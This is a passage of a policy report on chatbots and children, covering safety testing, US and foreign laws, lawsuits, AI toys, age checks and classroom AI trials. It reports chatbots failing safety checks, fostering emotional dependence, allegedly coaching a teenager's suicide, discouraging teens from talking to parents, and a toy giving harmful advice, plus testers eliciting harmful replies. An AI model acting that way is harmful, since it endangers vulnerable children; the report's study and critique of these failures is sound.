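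The chatbots failed 43.3% of the checks. When the researchers added an instruction saying that the user was a teenager and explaining how to behave, the figure fell to 24.9%. A chatbot failed a check if it went wrong in any version of the situation, so these figures are not shares of conversations. The instruction cut failures on emotional dependence from 54% to 15%, but did not reduce failures on indirect signs of suicide risk. Without the instruction, chatbots were about 12 percentage points more likely to offer a mental health diagnosis after a teenager pushed back. Arif, Borah and Mihalcea (2026), in *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI*, ran similar tests with simulated children aged 7 to 11. Chatbots did better when the wording hinted that a child was speaking, and better still when the researchers stated the age.

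Simulations of this kind need no consent because they involve no human participants. They can show that a chatbot is dangerous but not that it is safe, mainly because they can't measure harm to teenagers' lives, such as lost friendships. In addition, no teenagers checked whether the simulated ones sounded realistic, and the conversations lasted at most 20 exchanges. The AI grader was also less reliable at judging replies than at deciding which criteria applied.

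The next tests can use adults. For *Beyond "I Can't Help With That"* (2026), researchers showed real chatbot replies to professionals who work with 8- to 18-year-olds and asked whether each reply would leave the child better or worse off. Adult volunteers can also use a companion for weeks, as in the trial by OpenAI and MIT. Participants who used the chatbot more each day tended to be lonelier and more dependent on it, though lonely people may have used it more. A company that saw the same pattern in 19-year-olds would have a reason not to test 14-year-olds until it understood the cause.

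Only then would children take part, starting with low-risk studies. In *I am here for you* (2025), adolescents read and rated two chatbot conversations but did not chat themselves. Their parents had consented and the adolescents had assented. *Detecting AI Impostors* (2026) went further by having middle-school pupils at a summer camp play a game with a chatbot that imitated people their age. A university board had approved the study, parents and pupils had agreed, and staff watched for distress. Some children were "scared" or "weirded out" when the chatbot guessed their slang or interests, a reaction that tests with simulated children could not have revealed.

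A longer trial at home would need rules for stopping early and a person to call when a child is in danger. Even then it would miss rare harms. If none of 300 teenagers came to serious harm, the true rate could still be about 1%, or 10,000 among a million users. No trial can last a whole childhood, so the company would also have to release the product gradually and keep comparing users with non-users, as drug regulators keep watching for side effects after approval. Some of the ignorance on which the argument about consent relies would remain, but parents could reasonably judge the remaining risk.

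### What the Joint Statement asks for

UN agencies and other bodies signed the Joint Statement on children and AI on 19 January 2026, according to the association of national parliaments, a signatory (IPU, 2026). The campaign group 5Rights had spent a year pressing for the statement. 5Rights' *Children are not test subjects* says the statement makes clear that AI systems that have not been rigorously tested for safety before release, or designed to respect children's rights, "must never interact with or impact children".

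The text published by ITU recommends what governments and companies "should" do or "are encouraged to" do, but it does not bar untested AI from reaching children. Testing comes up in two places. Companies should regularly audit and assess their effects on children's rights, which "can refer to" testing a system on the ways children use it. Developers should also stress-test models repeatedly during development. The signatories set no pass mark and did not ask anyone to keep failing products off the market.

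5Rights' reading has some support. The assessments are meant to prevent "potential impacts" as well as find actual ones, and a company can hardly prevent an impact it first looks for after release. The signatories also wanted AI that imitates human interaction to include safeguards against unhealthy emotional attachment. So it is fair to infer that companies should assess such products before release, but not that the signatories would forbid a release without proof of safety.

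Some passages weigh against an outright ban. The signatories wanted AI to be accessible to all children, and children to take part in designing, developing and reviewing it. Children can't review a system if they aren't allowed to use it until someone has proved it safe.

In the open letter of July 2026, the children's rights group CRIN and more than 100 other organisations called for precertification, or proof of safety before sale, which the Joint Statement does not require. The signatories did not explain how a company could gather that proof without letting some children use an unproven product. A law based on the letter would need an exception for reviewed trials, or companies would have no lawful way to meet its standard.

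## Chatbots and toys used by children: evidence and rules

In 2026 New York and California passed laws on how chatbots may behave with people under 18. Neither state requires companies to prove that a product is safe before selling it, a requirement that CRIN and its co-signatories want. Legislators relied on surveys, undercover tests and lawsuits rather than waiting for staged trials, and this evidence supports some of the new rules much better than others.

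### How teenagers use chatbots

Surveys leave little doubt that most American teenagers use chatbots, but they differ on how many confide in them. Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that advises parents and campaigns on children's media, found in 2025 that 72% of teenagers had tried an AI companion and 52% used one at least a few times a month, according to El Cronista's *NY bans AI chatbots from pretending to be human with kids* (2026). A Pew Research Center survey that autumn, which asked about particular uses, found that 64% used chatbots but only 12% had sought emotional support or advice from one.

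The 72% counts teenagers who have tried a companion even once, so it includes many who were only curious. The 12%, which is still about two and a half million people, is a better guide to how many rely on a chatbot for comfort, though some may not admit it.

OpenAI says that teenagers spend under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average, and that nearly nine in ten teenage users use it for learning, information, skills or productivity (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). Both figures could be right even if a minority of teenagers are in trouble. If one teenager in 20 spent three hours a day on ChatGPT and the rest spent five minutes, the average would be just under 14 minutes.

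### What chatbots tell researchers who pose as teenagers

In 2025 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, opened ChatGPT accounts posing as 13-year-olds and asked about self-harm, eating disorders and drugs. Its researchers then sent the same prompts repeatedly through OpenAI's developer interface and judged 53% of 1,200 replies harmful. Two other campaign groups, ParentsTogether Action and the Heat Initiative, spent 50 hours talking to Character.AI, a platform for chatting with invented characters, using accounts registered to children. They counted 669 harmful exchanges, about one every five minutes.

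The testers were trying to elicit harmful replies, and the groups set their own definitions of harm, so the rates don't show how often an ordinary teenager would see such replies. The developer interface also lacks some of the protections in the ChatGPT app. But the results show that the products could produce harmful replies, and they are consistent with what Mock and colleagues found with simulated teenagers.

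Companies have since changed their products. Character.AI stopped letting under-18s hold open-ended chats in November 2025. According to Biometric Update's *California child-safety laws expand age checks to addictive feeds, AI chatbots*, OpenAI introduced ChatGPT for Teens in August 2026 and applies it automatically to users who say they are 13 to 17 or whom its system estimates to be under 18. Common Sense Media has questioned whether the protections work as intended.

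### What months of use do to a teenager

There is much less evidence about effects. The trial by OpenAI and MIT was short and enrolled only adults. Huang and colleagues (2024) surveyed 3,843 Chinese adolescents twice over several months. Those with mental health problems in the first survey were more likely to depend on AI in the second, but dependence in the first did not predict worse mental health later. If this holds generally, poor mental health leads teenagers to depend on AI more than dependence on AI harms their mental health. However, the study measured dependence on all kinds of AI, and a few months may be too short for the harm that parents fear to appear.

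Chatbots may also help. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* (2025) cites a Stanford study in which 30 of about 1,000 young adult students (3%) said the companion chatbot Replika had temporarily stopped their suicidal thoughts. The students were all Replika users who had volunteered, and nobody could check what they would have done without it. Together with the trials of therapy chatbots, the study is a reason to think that cutting lonely teenagers off from every chatbot would do some harm.

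### The deaths and the lawsuits

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI. CTV News' *California enacts first US law requiring AI chatbot safety measures* reports her allegations that he had fallen in love with a chatbot inspired by *Game of Thrones*, and that when he was struggling with suicidal thoughts it urged him to "come home" seconds before he died. Character.AI and Google settled several lawsuits over minors around January 2026, according to the New York State Senate's *AI Chatbot Ban for Minors Passes Internet & Technology Committee*, which left the allegations in those cases untested in court.

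Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died in April 2025. His parents allege that ChatGPT coached him in planning his death. OpenAI denies responsibility and has argued in court papers that ChatGPT directed him to help more than 100 times and that he got round its safeguards. *A Victory for Children*, from the office of Senator Steve Padilla, presents the coaching as fact. Padilla co-wrote the California law named after Raine. Chat logs can show what ChatGPT told him, but they do not by themselves establish whether he would have lived without it.

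On 14 October 2026 Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts. Florida had sued in June. The eight states accuse OpenAI of designing ChatGPT to encourage emotional dependence and of misleading users about the risks, according to TheWrap's *OpenAI Sued by 8 States Over ChatGPT Safety Concerns*. Arizona alleges that ChatGPT sometimes discourages teenagers from sharing personal information with their parents. Some of the complaints also allege that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe for children under 13, according to The Free Press Journal's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI, Say ChatGPT Is 'Hurting Kids'*. OpenAI says ChatGPT is for people aged 13 and over and that under-18s need a parent's permission.

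The states' task is easier because they rely mainly on consumer protection law. To win on deception, they have to show that OpenAI misled people about safety, but not that ChatGPT caused any particular death. Outlook India's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI Over ChatGPT's Child Safety Failures* notes that many of the alleged incidents may predate the version of ChatGPT for teenagers. That would matter for what a court orders OpenAI to change, but much less for whether the company's earlier claims were true.

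Lawsuits can't show how often chatbots cause deaths. Well over 1,000 Americans aged 13 to 17 die by suicide each year. If 72% of them had tried an AI companion, the same share as among teenagers in general, more than 700 users would die by suicide each year even if companions had no effect. To find an effect, researchers would have to show that users die more often than similar teenagers who don't use companions. This is hard because lonely and depressed teenagers are more likely both to use companions and to die by suicide. Lawsuits also can't show how many suicides chatbots prevent, because nobody sues when a chatbot talks a teenager out of suicide.

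This uncertainty matters more for some rules than for others. It is wrong for a chatbot to help a child plan her death or to tell her that it is human, so rules against either don't need a trial to justify them. The case for a two-hour daily limit or a ban on chatbot memory depends on a prediction about what prolonged use does to teenagers, and the evidence for that prediction is weak.

### California's first attempts

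California's earlier law, SB 243, has been in force since January 2026. Its text, reproduced in LegiScan's *Companion chatbots* (2025), defines a companion chatbot as an AI system with "adaptive, human-like responses" that can meet a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship over several interactions. Companies that offer one must have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. If a company knows that a user is a minor, it must also tell them they are talking to AI, remind them at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures against sexual images. Someone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000.

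The words "knows that a user is a minor" weakened the law, because a company that didn't ask users their age might not know which ones were minors. On the day he signed it, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, the California Legislature's *AB 1064 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025), which would have barred companies from offering children a companion chatbot that was foreseeably capable of, for example, encouraging self-harm. Newsom feared that this would amount to a total ban. His concern was reasonable, because almost any chatbot that can hold a free conversation is foreseeably capable of saying something harmful.

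Common Sense Media and OpenAI then backed a ballot measure but dropped it in favour of ordinary legislation, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. That legislation became SB 1119, or Adam's Law, which Newsom signed on 10 September 2026. OpenAI supported the law, which may mean that it is workable or that it requires little of a company that had already built a version of its chatbot for teenagers.

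### Two models of law

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed S9051-B on 28 October. The New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) lists 12 kinds of "unsafe" feature that companies may not offer to minors. California lets companies design their own chatbots but requires them to assess the risks and follow many safeguards. GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) reproduces these safeguards in full.

| | New York S9051-B | California SB 1119 |
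|---|---|---|
| Which chatbots | Generative AI that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses", with narrow exceptions | AI with human-like responses that can meet a user's social needs |
| Main method | Ban on 12 kinds of feature | Risk assessment, default limits and reasonable measures against 14 kinds of conduct |
| Users of unknown age | Get the restricted version | Company must determine their age or protect everyone as a child |
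| Memory | No use of personal or health details after 12 hours or from an earlier session | Off unless a parent changes it, with an exception for safety |
| Time limits | None | One hour at a stretch and two hours a day, unless a parent changes them |
| Outside check | None | Independent audits, generally from 2029 |
| Who can sue | Attorney general | Public prosecutors, and children who suffer actual harm |
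| Largest civil penalty | $25,000 per violation | $15,000 per affected child |
| In force | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, but most duties from 1 July |

The New York and California definitions differ more than they seem to. New York's covers nearly every modern chatbot, since they all adapt to what the user types. It exempts customer service bots and tools for research or technical help, but only if they cannot respond on other topics. California's definition depends on what a chatbot can do, whether or not the company designed it as a friend. According to an analysis published by Mondaq (2026), California's law will probably cover some general-purpose chatbots that remember past conversations. A company could argue that the law doesn't cover an assistant without memory because it can't sustain a relationship.

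California's enacted text requires companies to assess a chatbot's risks before they release it or substantially modify it, not annually as some reports say. This addresses the complaint about untested products better than an annual assessment would. The company has to assess physical, financial and serious psychological harm as well as privacy and discrimination, and take reasonable steps against the risks it finds. No official has to approve the assessment before release, so the law imposes a documented duty of care but doesn't require a licence. The audits check whether the company followed the law. Companies with less than $500 million in yearly revenue are exempt from audits until 2032, although a small company may well make the riskiest companion chatbot.

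As written, California's SB 1119 deletes SB 243's special duties towards minors on 1 January 2027, but its own safeguards for them do not start until 1 July 2027. During those six months, companies will still have to determine ages and keep a suicide protocol, but the state will not require the break reminders or the measures against sexual images.

### A lonely 15-year-old

Suppose a 15-year-old opens the general assistant that she uses for chemistry homework and types that she eats lunch alone and nobody likes her.

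New York's law covers the assistant because it can talk about anything. It may tell her that many people her age feel this way, suggest joining a club, and ask whether there is an adult at school she trusts, but it may not say that it cares about her or is her friend. "I think you'd be good company" is framed as a personal opinion and is probably also flattery. "I'm sorry you're going through this" is harder to judge, because most people would read it as good manners but a strict reader could call it a claim to human emotion.

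The assistant may answer a teenager's questions about her feelings, but it may not bring them up unprompted once she has gone back to chemistry. A company that wants to be safe will have it give her a list of suggestions and a helpline number. She might find that cold, but a cold response would help some teenagers if it led them to talk to a person instead.

In California, if the assistant counts as a companion chatbot, it has more freedom. It may ask how long she has felt like this, and it may praise her as long as the praise is not "excessive" and out of proportion. It may not claim a special understanding of her, encourage her to rely on it for emotional support, or suggest that she needs to come back often, so "Talk to me whenever you feel like this" would be a problem. The session ends after an hour, even if she is still explaining what happened. A parent whose account is linked to hers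 can extend the limit, but that does not help if the trouble is at home.

California judges a company by whether it took reasonable measures, so a single bad reply does not necessarily break the law. In New York, a feature is unsafe if it produces a forbidden output "at any point" in an interaction. A company could argue that a single bad reply is not a feature, but it would risk $25,000 per violation.

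Suppose a girl tells an assistant on Monday that she has thought about killing herself, and on Tuesday, in a new session, asks how many of her mother's sleeping tablets would be dangerous. On its own, the second message could be an ordinary safety question, but after Monday's disclosure it suggests she may be at risk. New York forbids the assistant from using what she said about her mental health in an earlier session, with no exception for her safety. California's rules also turn memory off, but their definition of memory excludes information needed to keep a child safe.

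If the company decides that a suicide attempt is a credible and imminent threat, California requires it to notify a linked parent, unless that would endanger the child, or to connect the child directly to a crisis line. A separate, older New York law requires companies to refer suicidal users to crisis services, but it applies only to AI companions, under a narrower definition that may exclude a homework assistant. New York's attorney general can write rules under the new law, and one of the first should be a safety exception to the memory ban, if the statute allows it.

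New York's approach is stronger against deception because a company cannot avoid the rule against claiming to be human by assessing the risk, and a parent can understand the rule without reading an audit. California's approach handles the Tuesday question better, and a state could combine the two.

### Federal rules

Congress has left most of this regulation to the states. In October 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act, which would ban AI companions for minors, require companies to verify every user's age, and make it a crime to offer minors a chatbot that solicits sexual conduct or promotes suicide, with fines of up to $100,000. The ban covers chatbots designed to simulate friendship, companionship or therapy, so it might not cover a general assistant. The bill had not become law by late October 2026, when an Associated Press report carried by Boston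 25 News, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, described Congress as doing little to regulate AI. If Congress does not pass the bill before this session ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the main federal law, the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998. A company that directs a service at children under 13, or knows that a user is under 13, must get a parent's verifiable consent before collecting the child's personal information. The FTC tightened its rule under the Act in 2025, and companies had to comply by April 2026. In most cases they now need separate consent to share a child's data with others, which the FTC explained includes sharing it to train AI. The Act does not protect children aged 13 or older, and it does not regulate what a chatbot says to a child of any age.

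In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta, Google's parent Alphabet and Character.AI, to explain how they test companion chatbots for effects on children. Such an order can require companies to disclose information, but it doesn't set a safety standard.

### Toys that talk back

Toys with chatbots reach children who are too young to type. In November 2025 the consumer group PIRG reported that Kumma, a teddy bear running on an OpenAI model, had told testers where to find knives and matches and discussed sexual practices. OpenAI cut off the toy's maker, which stopped selling the bear and later brought it back. Researchers at Cambridge then watched 14 small children play with an AI toy. When a five-year-old told it "I love you", the toy answered with a reminder to follow its guidelines. The reply did no obvious harm, but it was strange for a toy built to be affectionate.

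California's SB 867 imposes a four-year moratorium on companies making or selling toys with chatbots for children under 16, according to Mondaq's *California Signs Nation-Leading AI Chatbot And Social Media Laws* (2026). New York's legislature passed a five-year moratorium while a task force studies how the toys affect development, as MultiState's *New York Passes Sweeping AI Legislation Targeting Chatbots and Pricing* reports.

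A moratorium makes more sense for toys than for chatbots in general. A four-year-old cannot judge what an AI teddy bear tells her or report that it frightened her, and she loses little by having an ordinary bear. The evidence against the toys is no better than the evidence against companion chatbots, but delaying them would do much less harm. The moratorium's weakness is that it would not cover an app running the same model on a tablet beside the bear. The app would have to comply only with SB 1119.

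### Rules elsewhere

The European Union's ban on AI that exploits people's vulnerabilities due to age has applied since February 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. The European Commission's guidelines give the example of a toy that rewards children for taking on increasingly risky challenges. The ban would be much harder to apply to an AI companion that makes a 14-year-old somewhat lonelier over two years, because someone has to show both that it distorted the child's behaviour and that the actual or likely harm is significant. In a non-binding resolution in November 2025, the European Parliament called for a minimum age of 16 for AI companions.

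In February 2023, before the EU adopted the AI Act, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing risks to minors and the lack of any real age check. It fined Replika's developer €5 million in 2025. An Italian law passed that year requires a parent's consent before a child under 14 uses AI. This leaves parents to judge the products, with no more test results to guide them than parents in other countries have.

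China restricts chatbot relationships with minors more than the American states do. Its rules on AI that imitates human interaction, in force since July 2026, forbid companies to offer minors virtual partners or relatives and require a guardian's consent for younger children. Chinese companies also work under censorship rules that no American court would allow, so their compliance is little evidence of whether the same ban would survive a court challenge in New York.

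Under industry codes that took effect in Australia in March 2026, companion chatbots must keep children away from sexual material and from content that encourages suicide, self-harm or disordered eating. Many must check users' ages to do this. Companies face fines of up to A$49.5 million. The codes regulate content, so an affectionate chatbot that is very hard to stop using could comply if it keeps the restricted material from children.

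### Age checks and everyone's privacy

To treat children differently, a company has to find out which users are children, which means asking adults about their age too. In New York, an adult who declines to prove her age gets the children's version of the chatbot, which can't offer personal opinions or remember earlier conversations. In California, a company may avoid checking ages by treating all users as children, but the two-hour limit then applies to adults whose age it does not know.

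New York and California have both tried to make age checks less intrusive. New York requires companies to offer more than one method, including at least one that doesn't rely on government ID or that lets the user stay anonymous to the company. Companies must delete the information afterwards unless another law requires them to keep it. California relies mainly on an age range that the phone's operating system sends to the app, so the chatbot company doesn't need to see the user's ID. The FTC said in February 2026 that it would not enforce the children's privacy rule against companies that collect data only to check ages, if they protect the data and then delete it.

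California's age signal protects privacy because it relies on weak evidence, the age someone enters when setting up an account on the operating system. A 15-year-old who sets up her own phone can claim to be 30. Browsers send no signal, so the company has to make a reasonable determination of the user's age, and the attorney general's proposed rules would not let it rely on the user's word. The state would therefore accept roughly the same self-reported age in an app that it rejects on a website.

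Face scans are harder to fool but make mistakes. Suppose a company scans a million adults and 100,000 teenagers, and the scan misjudges 5% of each group. Then 50,000 adults get the child's version until they prove their age some other way, and 5,000 teenagers get the adult version. Unless the scan improves, the company can reduce one kind of error only by increasing the other. The privacy objection is therefore a good reason to make the child's version tolerable for adults, since fewer of them will then need to prove their age.

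### Vague terms

Business groups call New York's law unconstitutionally vague and overbroad, according to *NY Bars AI Chatbots From Using Emotional Tactics With Kids* (Atkins, 2026). The Business Council argued in *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* (2026) that an earlier draft would effectively ban minors from increasingly essential tools. The enacted version still forbids a chatbot to imply a "professional relationship" or "authority figure role", and a program that introduces itself as a child's maths tutor arguably implies both. The exception for research and technical help could cover such a program only if it refused to discuss anything else.

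Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit that works on data protection, told the Associated Press that the bill's wording leaves open "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". She is right that "flattery" and "emotional appeals" are unclear. New York's attorney general can define these terms, and only that office can sue, so companies will not face private lawsuits over them. But the office helped write the bill, so companies' lawyers will not assume it will be lenient.

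California's terms are also vague, since "disproportionate to the context" is not much clearer than "flattery". But a California company can defend itself by showing what it did to prevent the problem, so it has less reason to remove every kind word.

### Free speech

President Trump's order against state AI laws was meant to spare child-safety rules, so the First Amendment is the greater threat to both states' laws. Courts have not settled whether a chatbot's output counts as speech. In May 2025, the federal judge in the Garcia case said she was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that it does.

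If chatbot output is protected speech, the strength of the evidence that it harms children could decide whether the rules survive in court. In 2011 the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors because the studies showed at best a correlation between the games and aggression, and the state had to bear the risk of uncertainty. New York would have the same trouble defending its bans on chatbots expressing opinions and asking emotional questions. Its ban on chatbots claiming to be human is much easier to defend, because the First Amendment does not protect a company that misleads customers about its product.

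Other rulings favour the states. In June 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring age checks on pornographic websites, which suggests that both states can use age checks to keep sexual material from minors. That September a federal appeals court refused to block most of California's law on addictive social media feeds, which also regulates how a product is designed. California's risk assessments are more vulnerable to legal challenge. In August 2024 the same appeals court blocked an earlier California law's requirement that companies assess whether their services might expose children to harmful material, because it forced them to express opinions about lawful content. SB 1119 asks about harms to the child instead of harmful material, and most of the assessment stays private. These differences seem intended to address that ruling, but a company would still have to state in writing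 that its chatbot's words might harm a child.

### Moving to worse products

Teenagers who find the permitted chatbot dull may look for another. When American states began requiring age checks for pornography, Lang and colleagues (2025) found that searches for the largest site that complied fell by 51%, while searches for the largest site that did not comply rose by 48%. Searches for tools that disguise a user's location rose by 24%. New York authorities can sue a foreign companion app but may struggle to collect, and there is no company to sue when a 16-year-old downloads a model to his own laptop.

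Searches do not measure visits, and the pornography laws excluded minors completely. Under both chatbot laws, a 15-year-old can still get help with chemistry, advice about a quarrel or an answer about contraception, so she has less reason to go elsewhere. The risk that teenagers will go elsewhere is greater if companies decide to exclude them. California gives companies a reason to do so, since a company that excludes children escapes nearly all of the new duties. A teenager whom Character.AI turned away in 2025 may have gone to a friend, to ChatGPT or to an app with no safeguards. Only a survey that follows the same teenagers from one product to the next could show which.

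## AI in schools: evidence and rules

A 15-year-old can delete an AI companion she dislikes, but she can't easily refuse software her school has bought. The law requires her to attend, and the school often consents to the software in her parents' place, so the argument that unhappy customers can leave is weak in schools. Schools have one advantage over companies that sell to families, which is that a teacher can watch how pupils use a program and a single decision can remove it from every classroom.

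Trials can test whether AI that teaches or assists pupils helps them learn. A separate question is whether software should make decisions about pupils, such as their grades, school admission or punishment. Errors in these decisions can be more serious, since a wrong exam grade can lose someone a university place, while a bad hint from a tutoring program may waste ten minutes.

### What pupils learn with AI

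*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known trial, run at a large Turkish high school. It took place in autumn 2023 and covered nearly 1,000 pupils in about 50 classes, according to PsyPost. In four 90-minute maths sessions, pupils practised a topic and then sat an exam on it without help. Some classes practised with an ordinary chatbot running on GPT-4, some with a version that gave hints but withheld the answer, and the rest without AI.

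Pupils with the ordinary chatbot solved 48% more practice problems than those without AI but scored 17% lower on the exam, KQED reported. Pupils with the hint-giving version solved 127% more practice problems and did about as well on the exam as pupils without AI. The pupils who used AI overestimated how much they had learned, according to Knowledge at Wharton. A school that judged either chatbot by homework marks or by asking pupils would have wrongly concluded that it helped them learn.

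The trial used a model that is now more than three years old, and its ordinary chatbot got the problems right only about half the time. Current models seldom get school maths wrong, so the exact figures are out of date. But many of the pupils just asked for the answer, and copying an answer teaches little whether or not it is correct. A more reliable chatbot may also make copying more tempting.

Other trials have had better results. *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025) reports on a World Bank trial of a six-week after-school English programme in Nigeria's Edo State. Pupils in the first year of senior secondary school used Microsoft Copilot, which also ran on GPT-4, with guidance from teachers. Their English scores rose by 0.23 standard deviations compared with pupils outside the programme, enough to move an average pupil to about the 59th percentile. The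 gain on the whole test was 0.31 standard deviations, but it also covered AI and digital skills, which the comparison group had not been practising.

The comparison group in the Nigerian trial had no extra lessons, so the trial can't separate the effect of the AI from that of additional hours with a teacher and a computer. A trial in Ghana by Henkel and colleagues (2024) has the same weakness. About 1,000 pupils in grades 3 to 9 took part, and those who had an extra hour a week with Rori, a maths tutor on WhatsApp, made considerably more progress over eight months. The distinction may not matter to schools that are short of teachers, as long as they can afford the whole package, but it does matter to a school choosing between an AI tutor and an extra hour with a teacher.

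LearnLM Team, Google and Eedi (2025), in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*, tested AI tutoring with 165 pupils in five British secondary schools. The pupils got help by text chat on a maths platform, either from human tutors or from a Google model adapted for teaching. Those who had the AI's help later solved 66.2% of new problems on the next topics, against 60.7% for those with human tutors alone. The group was small, and Google and Eedi were testing their own products. A human tutor also checked each message the AI drafted before the pupil saw it, so the result supports supervised AI tutoring but is little evidence about pupils using a chatbot alone.

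Ordinary chatbots do not always harm learning. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) had undergraduates study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay in a supervised room, with or without AI. Those with AI did better on a test taken without it immediately afterwards, and a smaller gain remained a week later. The gain lasted for students who used the AI as a tutor but faded for those who had it write for them. In *Generative AI alone may not be enough*, Chen, Judicke and colleagues (2025) gave students learning mathematical proof an AI tutor that commented on their attempts and a chatbot that answered questions. The students' homework improved. Those who used the chatbot more tended to have lower midterm scores, while those who used the tutor often tended to have higher final exam scores. Less confident students used both tools more,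 so these links may partly reflect differences between students.

Overall, the trials give more support to limits on what AI does for pupils than to limits on whether they use it. Software looks safe and sometimes useful when it makes pupils attempt problems themselves, but is risky when it does the work for them.

Of these trials, only the Ghanaian one included primary-school children, whom the strictest new rules protect, and none lasted longer than a school year. A test after six weeks can't show whether a child who always had hints will persist with a hard book at 16. Lance Izumi of the Pacific Research Institute, a free-market think tank, told Wickham (2026), in *AI restrictions spread as K-12 school year begins*, that nobody is tracking the long-term learning of pupils who use AI. *The Path to Conversational AI Tutors* (2026) notes that few thorough evaluations exist, even for well-known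 products. FutureEd reported that Rismanchian, one of the researchers behind a 2026 working paper on AI and maths, fears that pupils are giving up the effort of thinking in writing and science too. This may be right but is still conjecture.

### England's exam grades in 2020

The best-known case of software making decisions about pupils used a formula rather than AI in the modern sense. When England cancelled its school exams in 2020 because of the pandemic, the exam regulator, Ofqual, needed another way to award A-level grades, on which university places depend. Teachers predicted each pupil's grade and ranked the pupils in each subject. Ofqual expected the predictions to be too generous, so for larger groups its formula discarded them. Instead, it calculated how many of each grade a school should get, mainly from the school's results in the previous three years, adjusted for how well the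 current pupils had done in earlier exams. It then assigned the grades in rank order.

If nobody at a school had earned the top grade in maths for three years, even a brilliant pupil ranked first there could have almost no chance of getting it, however good her own work was. In small groups, where past results are a poor guide, the formula relied partly or wholly on teachers' predictions. Private schools teach more small classes, and the share of their pupils' results in the top two grades rose by 4.7 percentage points, compared with 2 points at state comprehensives.

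The formula lowered nearly 40% of teachers' predictions. Pupils got their results on 13 August and protested, and four days later the government abandoned the formula and used the teachers' grades instead. The share of A-levels awarded one of the top two grades rose from about 28% to about 38%. Ofqual had been right that teachers were generous, and some universities now had far more qualified applicants than places. But in Ofqual's own tests, the formula had predicted the exact grade only about 60% of the time. It kept national results steady but got many individual grades wrong, and the pupils affected had no exam paper to support an appeal.

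Better data would have reduced those mistakes, but a pupil could still have objected to her grade depending on the results of earlier pupils at her school. That objection is to the method itself, so it would apply equally to a modern AI that predicted grades very accurately.

### What Europe forbids and what it regulates

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned the use of AI to infer people's emotions in education or at work, except for medical or safety purposes. The preamble gives two reasons: the science is doubtful, because people express emotions differently across cultures and situations, and such systems are intrusive where one side has much more power than the other. The second reason would still hold if the science improved.

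According to the European Commission's non-binding guidelines, the ban on inferring emotions in schools covers only inferences from biometric data such as faces, voices or typing patterns. It prohibits a camera system that judges from pupils' faces whether they are paying attention. It doesn't cover a program that guesses from an essay's wording that its author is unhappy, or exam software that only tracks where a pupil is looking. Under the guidelines, the exceptions are also narrow, so a school can't justify monitoring everybody's stress as healthcare.

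The Act's high-risk list for education covers AI used to decide admission, evaluate what pupils have learned, judge what level of education someone should receive, and detect cheating in tests. It does not cover AI used in discipline for anything other than cheating in tests. The duties for the listed uses start in December 2027 because of the delay that also affects hospital triage.

*New York bans AI in primary school, three months after Norway did* (Stan, 2026) describes the Act as regulating AI used on pupils but not AI used by them. This is roughly right for a chatbot that helps with homework. But the Act's list of high-risk uses includes evaluations that steer a pupil's learning, so a tutoring program that assesses pupils and then chooses their next lessons may well be high-risk.

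The United States has no equivalent list, but public universities must respect the Constitution. In 2022 a federal judge in Ohio held that Cleveland State had carried out an unreasonable search by making a student show his bedroom on camera before an online test. Software that claims to detect AI-written essays has caused more trouble. Liang and colleagues (2023) tested seven detectors on 91 essays by non-native English speakers, and on average the detectors wrongly flagged 61% of them. Both the detectors and the AI models used to write essays have changed since then. Even a false-positive rate of 1% would lead to 100 false accusations for every 10,000 honest essays, and a pupil has no easy way to prove that she wrote her own.

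### American rules on records, surveys and consent

Federal law concentrates on pupils' information. The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act of 1974 (FERPA) applies to schools that take federal education money. It lets parents see their child's records and generally requires the school to get their written consent before sharing records that identify the child. However, a school may treat a software company as a "school official" if the company does work that staff would otherwise do and the school controls how the company uses the records. Most classroom software gets pupils' data this way, without anyone asking the parents.

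FERPA does little to protect students from bad automated decisions. Parents can ask to see a score the school keeps on file and to have factual mistakes corrected, but they can't use the law to contest the judgement behind a grade. The Supreme Court ruled in 2002 that they can't sue under it either. The Education Department can withhold money from a school that breaks the law, but it is not known to have ever done so.

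Under the 1978 Protection of Pupil Rights Amendment (PPRA), schools need parents' consent before requiring pupils to take a survey that is funded by the Education Department and asks about any of eight sensitive topics, including mental health, religion, sexual behaviour and family income. For other surveys on these topics, schools must generally tell parents and let them opt out. Congress had questionnaires in mind. A tutoring program that asks a girl why she is upset and stores her answer collects the same kind of information, but it is far from clear that this counts as a survey.

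For children under 13, companies must also follow the children's online privacy law. The Federal Trade Commission lets a school consent on parents' behalf if the company uses the data only for the school's purposes. This permission exists only as guidance. In 2024 the Commission proposed adding it to the rule that implements the law, but left it out of the 2025 version.

According to CalMatters' *Tech companies are selling kids' data* (2026), a California law that Governor Newsom signed in September 2026 bars companies from training AI on student data if they know schools use their products and they design or market those products for students. The law probably won't cover apps that pupils use on a friend's or coach's suggestion.

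### State and district limits

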